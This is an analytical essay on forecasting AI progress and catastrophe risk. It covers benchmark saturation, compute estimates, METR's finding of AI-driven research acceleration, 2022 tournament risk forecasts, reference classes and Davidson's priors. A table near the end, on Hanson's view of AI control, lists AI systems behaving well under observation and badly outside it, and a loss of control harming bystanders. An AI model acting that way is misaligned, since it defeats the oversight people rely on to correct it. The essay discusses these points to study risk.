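A change in a trend line can come from the models or from the tests. Saturated benchmarks usually make progress look slower than it is. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, so that a perfect model scores 97%. If a model's score rises from 90% to 95%, its odds of answering correctly appear to roughly double, from 9 to 19. Measured against the real ceiling of 97%, the odds rise nearly fourfold, from about 13 to 48. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, but saturation alone would more likely hide a speed-up than create a false one.

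Saturation also makes individual results much noisier. The 12-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set has few very long tasks, and for many of them METR can only guess how long people would take. At the low end of the interval, the model barely improved on its predecessor, while at the high end it had already passed Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year. A fast trend that depends on the last one or two models is therefore weak evidence of a break.

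Changing the tasks can alter the slope of the whole series. METR revised its task set in January 2026. Under the original version, the 50% time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 2.3 hours for GPT-5, released 29 months later, a doubling time of about 6.2 months. The newsletter Understanding AI, evidently using the revised version, gives 4 minutes and 3 hours, a doubling time of about 5.2 months. The revision thus made measured progress between the same two models nearly 20% faster. Forecasters who combine old and new figures in one chart could easily mistake this for a structural break.

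Benchmarks can also improve faster than the wider ability they are meant to measure. AI companies train their models heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and the measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study concentrate on those subjects. The Epoch index and time horizons both sped up in 2024, but any error from this kind of training would affect both, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement between independent measures would be. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems, only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. However, WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected.

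The WeirdML result is a good reason not to assume that everything sped up, but it doesn't show that the other speed-ups weren't real. By autumn 2026 AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics, which bad benchmark design can't explain. AI research is largely programming, so the narrower speed-up may be the relevant one for forecasting it.

### What compute-based forecasts assumed

Another group of forecasts extrapolates growth in computing power. The AI Futures Project's model uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. These forecasts rely on outside estimates of how much compute companies use, which are very uncertain. Epoch AI's table gives about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a more than fivefold range. When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario, it estimated that no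 leading company had done a substantially larger training run than that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it could not rule one out.

Errors in such estimates change how much a forecaster should expect progress to slow if compute grows more slowly. Suppose effective compute rose 100-fold over some period, and outsiders attributed a 20-fold increase to training compute and a 5-fold increase to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied 35% of the growth. If training compute actually grew only 5-fold, algorithms supplied the other 20-fold, or 65%. A forecaster using the outsiders' estimate would predict that if training compute stopped growing, progress would fall to about a third of its previous pace, when the better estimate is about two-thirds.

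Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its revised forecast for AI takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in compute and staff to slow. If outside estimates overstated how fast training compute had been growing, the part of this delay due to training compute was too long.

For some models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, the training compute figures in Epoch AI's table are estimated from benchmark scores. A forecaster who used these figures to study how compute affects benchmark scores would partly be finding the relationship used to make the estimates.

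According to METR, faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. A forecast that only extended compute growth would therefore have missed it. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so slower compute growth could slow the discovery of better algorithms, even if training runs stayed small.

### The case for a temporary speed-up

Several critics accept that progress sped up but doubt that it will stay fast. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI companies have been scaling up expensive new methods from very low starting points. When a method takes 1% of a company's training budget, the company can increase it tenfold for little money. After two tenfold increases, the method costs as much as the original budget, and a third would be hard to afford. Progress would then return to roughly the old rate. Popst adds that the Epoch index sped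 up at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much. This is a strong argument against crediting AI with the 2024 break, but it doesn't rule out an AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic since late 2025.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos, Todd made a similar case about the newer speed-up, arguing that Mythos was a single data point and might be explained by an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR's later finding that training compute wasn't behind the speed-up weakens this explanation, as do the internal models that followed Mythos.

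Experiment compute is a more plausible alternative explanation. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it is a likely driver of the acceleration and that METR's finding covers only training compute. Under Cotra's formula, if experiment compute had doubled relative to its old trend, a 2.5-fold rise in research output would require a 3.1-fold increase in labour instead of 6.25-fold. Part of the apparent contribution of AI labour would then come from a larger compute budget, which may not keep growing as quickly. But METR, which saw the company's internal data, credited AI with most of the speed-up.

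Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, also objects to how far people have extended them. The report concerns the automation of AI research. It contains no evidence that an AI system good at this work would soon match experts in every other field, where data may be much harder to collect. The AI Futures Project's forecast for all white-collar work depends on that assumption.

A return to the old pace has seemed plausible before. *METR Time Horizons* described a scenario in which time horizons went back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026, and many forecasters thought something similar was possible, but by October progress was still on the faster trend. Two years of faster progress make it less likely that the 2024 speed-up was a blip, but the second speed-up in METR's data has lasted only about a year.

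The next year should help separate these explanations. If Anthropic's recent pace was temporary, its index should return to growing about 15 points a year, but if AI keeps speeding up research, the index should gain 29 points or more. That 14-point difference is much larger than the uncertainty in a single top model's score, which was about 2 to 5 points in either direction at the end of 2025. But the index can show the difference only if someone builds benchmarks hard enough for the models of late 2027.

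## AI risk forecasts and the choice of reference class

Forecasters usually find out within months whether they were right about AI's test scores. They have no such feedback on forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened, and if one killed everybody, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Their estimates of catastrophe risk therefore depend on which past events they treat as comparable and on arguments about how AI might differ from those events.

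### Risk forecasts from the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress was mainly about threats to humanity. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, analyse the results. The median forecasts for the period up to 2100 were:

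| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and four months of discussion changed neither side's view much. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if people were weighing the evidence impartially. It makes more sense if they were seeking support for what they already believed, on questions where no result would ever prove them wrong. Such a bias could explain the superforecasters' low estimates as easily as the experts' high ones.

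Waiting won't settle the disagreement either. The superforecasters put the probability that humanity survives AI until 2100 at 99.6%, and the experts put it at 97%. Survival would be only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts', so it would provide almost no evidence about which forecast was better.

In April and May 2023 the institute behind the tournament recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Both groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers might bring their views closer. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

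When 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on them and their views on long-run risk.

Faster AI progress than a sceptic expected may raise their estimate of extinction risk only slightly. Suppose a sceptic gives a 70% chance that AI will match humans at nearly everything by 2100, and a 0.5% chance that it will then cause extinction, for a total risk of 0.35%. Faster progress might raise the 70% to 95%, but the total would still be only 0.48%. Nearly all of the sceptic's disagreement with someone who puts the total at 3% is about what happens after such AI arrives, which no benchmark score measures directly. Faster progress could still matter more than this suggests, because it leaves people less time to prepare and so might raise the 0.5% too.

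More recent surveys show that the wording of the question also matters. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% when the question asked only about such outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems, even though the first question already included those cases.

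### The reference class problem

Suppose a 60-year-old man smokes and runs marathons. An insurer could estimate his chance of dying this year from the death rate of 60-year-old men, of smokers or of marathon runners, and would get three different answers. He belongs to all three groups, and the data don't determine which one the insurer should use. The group of 60-year-old male smokers who run marathons fits him better, but it may have too few members for a reliable death rate.

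Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It clearly affects anyone who defines probability as a frequency, since a frequency has to be counted within some class. Hájek (2007), *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability face it as well, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional on some description of the case. The man then has one probability of dying given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and the two don't contradict each other. But the insurer still has to decide which one to use to set the premium.

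The problem is much worse for AI catastrophe, because the class that fits best has no members. A simple way to get a number from a class whose record contains few events, or none, is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If an event happened in s of N past cases, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(N + 2). Some rough calculations show how much the choice of class matters:

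| Reference class | Record | Implied chance that AI causes extinction this century |
|---|---|---|
| Species extinctions | A typical mammal species lasts about a million years | Under 0.01% |
| Predictions that the world will end or be transformed | None of, say, 200 came true | 0.5% |
| Earlier technologies | None of, say, 100 major ones wiped out humanity | 1% |
| Less capable species displaced by a more capable one | At least four other human species lived in the past 100,000 years, and none survives | 83% |

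Each of these classes has a weakness. Most mammal extinctions had causes unrelated to technology. The records of technologies and predictions can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The displacement class leaves out the many species that have done well alongside people, such as rats and chickens, and researchers still disagree about how far modern humans caused the disappearance of the species it includes.

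A forecaster might reasonably average the classes. With weights of 90% on species extinctions, 9% on earlier technologies and 1% on displacement, the average is about 0.9%, and displacement contributes roughly nine-tenths of it. Displacement alone would produce the superforecasters' 0.38% with a weight of about 0.5%, and the experts' 3% with a weight of about 3.6%. Nobody has a track record of judging weights that small. An averaged risk forecast can therefore mostly reflect how seriously the forecaster takes one analogy, even if it appears to combine a lot of evidence.

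Economic history provides another reference class, though it concerns the speed of change and not its danger. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson counts two well-supported jumps in growth. The human population doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting and gathering, then about every 900 years under farming. After the Industrial Revolution, world output doubled about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold in the first jump and 60-fold in the second. Hanson infers that after another such jump, perhaps caused by machine intelligence, the economy would double every week to every month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks to three months.

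The estimated chance of another jump depends on the unit of time. Two jumps in roughly 10,000 years imply a chance of about 0.3% in the next 15 years. But Hanson also counts in doublings, with nine in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. The same two jumps in 26 doublings imply a chance of about 8% in the next doubling, which also takes 15 years. This is more than 25 times the first estimate.

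### A worked example: Davidson's priors

Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, is probably the most careful use of reference classes for AI. It estimates when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person at no greater cost. It does not estimate whether AGI would lead to a catastrophe. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and knew only how much effort had gone into it and that nobody had succeeded.

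Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure up to 2020 give a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule implies that in 1956 the chance of success was 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the probability of success in the first year, 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

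1/(N + n/v)

where v, the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial belief. Suppose the first-year probability is 1/100 and 50 years have failed. With v = 10 the estimate falls only to 1/105, with v = 1 it falls to 1/150, and with v = 0.1 it falls to 1/600. Davidson thinks an update as large as the last or as small as the first is unreasonable, and mostly uses v = 1.

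With N = 300 and v = 1, the chance in the first year after 2020 is 1/364, and the chance of 16 more failures is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

This leaves a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson uses four reference classes to choose N. Applying the formula to each gives:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
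|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 (possible range 1/3000 to 1/50) | 4.2% (0.5% to 12%) |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 8.9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most relevant class. Its 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but people tend to remember the projects that succeeded, so Davidson's conservative estimate is well below what that record suggests. The high-impact class is a check on the method. If research fields are pursuing ten transformative technologies at once, a generous first-year probability for each would predict far more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects.

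The forecast also depends on the starting date. With a first-year probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% if counting starts in 2000, 8.9% if it starts in 1956, and 0.2% if it starts in 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate work. Davidson's central estimate increases from 4% to 15% if a trial is a rise in computing power instead of a calendar year, because computing power was growing fast. Davidson weighted these versions by judgement and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

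The method ignores how much progress AI has made. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar version will have 70 failures and ten years left, so its estimated chance of AGI by 2036 will fall from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. In the six years to 2026, AI went from making frequent mistakes in school mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis, but the formula counts those years only as six more failures. Davidson lists this as a weakness and presents the result as a starting point, to be updated on evidence about how close AGI is.

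AI has also changed one of the reference classes. At a rate of 1/170 a year for each problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems open at the start of 2026 would be solved about every 28 years, close to the actual record of one in 25 years. AI then solved two of them in under three months.

### The dispute over the outside view

Reference classes became popular among forecasters because of evidence that people plan badly. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish an essay 10 days before the deadline but finished it one day before, which is also when they said they usually finished such work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called forecasting from the record of similar cases the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the particular case the inside view.

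Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, were already arguing in 2005 about whether the outside view applies to AI. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) quotes at length Yudkowsky's position that no past situation resembled AI closely enough. An outside view is trustworthy when the reference class is obvious before anyone asks the question, because an opinion formed before choosing a class influences the choice.

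Hanson replied that people nearly always consider their own case exceptional, and that the outside view corrects this mistake. Someone could collect past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and count how many came true. Hanson conceded that choosing data to get a particular answer would bias the result, but thought inside views so unreliable that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement."

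Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* makes the objection more specific. The students' essays were like balls from one barrel. Many earlier draws had shown what was in it, and the next essay differed from the earlier ones no more than they differed from each other. Growth eras, apocalyptic cults and the origin of life don't come from one barrel. Yudkowsky calls arguing over such classes "reference class tennis", and adds that whatever AI does, someone can say afterwards that it resembled the right class all along, whether that is farming if growth jumps or failed prophecies if nothing happens.

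In the comments, Hanson denied wanting to end the argument. Hanson wrote that inside and outside views differ by degree, and that what matters is how well tested their categories are. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are categories too, so people who reason from them should show how well such reasoning has worked before. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a causal argument avoids the need for a reference class. But it doesn't show that the growth eras are a good reference class for AI, since a category can be well understood and still be a poor match.

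Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected to the term "outside view". Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* lists the things people had started to call by that name, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts, intuitive guesses about bias and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The rest gained credibility from the experiments with students despite being nothing like them. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the actual method. A reference class needs many cases that closely resemble each other, and any looser comparison is an analogy.

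One reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse words like "truth", and that checking the historical record had often made the reviewer's own beliefs more accurate. Another kept both terms because reasoning from patterns differs from reasoning about mechanisms. Neither objection undermines Kokotajlo's practical advice, which helps sort the classes in this section. Davidson's list of technologies is a small reference class, and the displaced human species are an analogy.

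Neither side has a clearly better record. In 2017 Hanson estimated in *An Outside View of AI Control* that AI able to do nearly all jobs was several centuries away, unless people first learned to copy human brains into software. That now looks far too long. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions about technology at each stage of his career. Base rates failed badly for the Millennium problems, but forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP by now were right. It is therefore more useful to ask when a particular reference class stops working than which side has the better record.

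### How to notice that a class has stopped applying

Forecasters can answer that question more fairly if they decide beforehand what would count as evidence. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the features that made the past cases comparable to the one being forecast.
2. For each feature, write down an observation that would show it no longer holds.
3. Check whether recent errors from this class run in one direction.
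4. Forecast the same quantity from other classes, and see how much the answer changes.
5. Decide in advance how far each observation would move the forecast.

Hanson's essay on AI control is a good case for the first two steps because it states its assumptions. Hanson compares AI to devices and organisations that people have already learned to control, and concludes that failures would mostly be local. Customers might go on bad dates and investors might lose money, but humanity would be fine. Hanson explicitly assumes that no single AI suddenly improves itself far beyond everything else. The observations in the right-hand column are only suggestions:

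| Feature of past control problems | Observation that would remove it |
|---|---|
| Most systems do narrow tasks | AI runs management, law or investment in most large firms with little supervision |
| Failures mainly hurt people connected with the system | One loss of control seriously harms many people who had nothing to do with the operator |
| People learn to control systems by watching real ones | AI systems repeatedly behave well under observation and badly outside it |
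| Different parts of society speed up together | AI research runs several times faster than before while most other activity doesn't |

Without a list of observations that would justify dropping the reference class, almost any news can look like a reason to drop it or to keep it. The observations should be specific enough that two people who disagree about AI risk would agree on whether they had happened. "Several times faster" is borderline, and a forecaster should replace it with a number.

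The third step needs some care because many errors in the same direction may have a single cause, as with the tournament's four underestimates of AI test results. If so, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors. They can still show which part of a reference class has failed. Forecasts of AI's scores and revenue have mostly been too low since 2022, but forecasts of its effect on GDP have not. That pattern is a reason to stop using old rates for benchmarks but not for the whole economy.

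In the fourth step, the spread between classes shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of class. If three plausible classes give 4%, 6% and 8%, the forecast changes little even if one of them turns out to be a poor fit. If two plausible classes give 0.01% and 83%, their average depends mostly on the weights, so the forecaster should publish the weights with it.

One way to carry out the fifth step is to choose Davidson's v at the start, which fixes how much each failure will count. Another is to assign a probability that the reference class has failed, and to decide in advance how much more likely the new observation would be if the class had failed.

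### Testing the procedure on AI that does AI research

The reference class in this test is AI progress at the pace human researchers set. Its main features are that people choose and run the experiments, research speeds up only when companies hire more people or buy more computing power, and better models don't make the next model arrive much sooner.

The first feature holds at least in part, because people at AI companies still direct the research. The other two look weaker since METR reported a faster pace at Anthropic. METR credits the speed-up mostly to AI, though its size and cause remain uncertain.

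Before that report, the long-standing argument for a feedback loop was mostly theoretical. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* describes philosopher David Thorstad's criticism of a version by philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that roughly constant design effort had doubled computer capacity every 18 months, so more intelligent designers should produce faster doublings. But the effort had not been constant, because the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace had grown enormously. Thorstad also found that many supposed examples of an intelligence explosion described rapid progress without giving evidence for it.

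That objection still matters after METR's report. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI could do much more research and still produce only a modest or temporary speed-up. A measured acceleration at one company over about a year is evidence of feedback, and much better evidence than Thorstad was criticising, but it doesn't show whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

A forecaster could have prepared for the report by deciding in advance how to update on it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in October 2026 they gave a 15% chance that the reference class of human-paced research had already failed, and judged a measured doubling of the pace to be four times as likely if it had failed as if it had not. A measured doubling would then raise the odds of failure from 0.18 to 0.71, a probability of 41%. If they put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027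 at 10% under the old class and 60% under the new one, their combined forecast would rise from 17.5% to 31%.

That is a large change, but the resulting forecast is still well below the AI Futures Project's view that such a system will probably arrive in 2027. To get past 50% with these numbers, the forecaster would have needed to believe, before seeing the report, that the old reference class was at least 50% likely to have failed. Someone could defend that starting point, but they should do so openly and not present the whole forecast as a consequence of METR's data.

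Anyone who runs this test now already knows the result, so a fair test needs later observations. A forecaster could write down today how they would respond if Anthropic's capability index gained 29 points in 2027, and if it gained 15.

Even then, a faster pace of AI research mainly affects when powerful AI arrives. It is directly relevant to only one of the four features in Hanson's control class, whether different parts of society speed up together. Someone who doubles their estimate of extinction risk because research has sped up needs a further argument, perhaps that people would have less time to observe each generation of AI before the next.

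### The cost of leaving a good class too early

People often claim that the old rules no longer apply, and they are usually wrong. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a forum post from August 2025, argues that AI can now do enough that historical base rates of individual impact no longer hold, and that people should adjust their careers accordingly. But its evidence is about what models can do, such as drafting a paper or proving a lemma. Showing that one person's chance of changing the world has changed would require separate evidence.

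Suppose a base rate gives an event a 5% chance, and someone argues that the reference class has failed and the right answer is 50%. If the event happens in 5% of such cases, staying at 5% gives an average squared error of 0.0475, and moving to 50% gives 0.25, about five times as much. If it happens in half of them, staying gives 0.45 and moving still gives 0.25. The two errors are equal when the event happens in 27.5% of cases. Moving all the way to 50% therefore makes sense only when such arguments have a fairly good record, or when this one is much better than usual.

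Raising a forecast only part of the way avoids most of the loss if the old base rate is right. In that case, moving from 5% to 15% raises the average penalty only from 0.0475 to 0.0575. If the event happens half the time, the same move cuts the penalty from 0.45 to 0.37.

Underestimating the risk of extinction could also do more harm than overestimating it, because people might neglect a danger they can't undo. That is a good reason to spend money on safety even at a probability of 0.38%, but not a reason to raise the probability. Forecasters who inflate a number because the outcome would be terrible make it useless for comparing AI with other dangers such as pandemics, where the same reasoning would inflate the number too.

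A forecaster who stops using a reference class should also say what evidence would justify using it again. If Anthropic's index returns to its earlier pace by the end of 2027, the reference class of human-paced research will deserve most of its old weight again.
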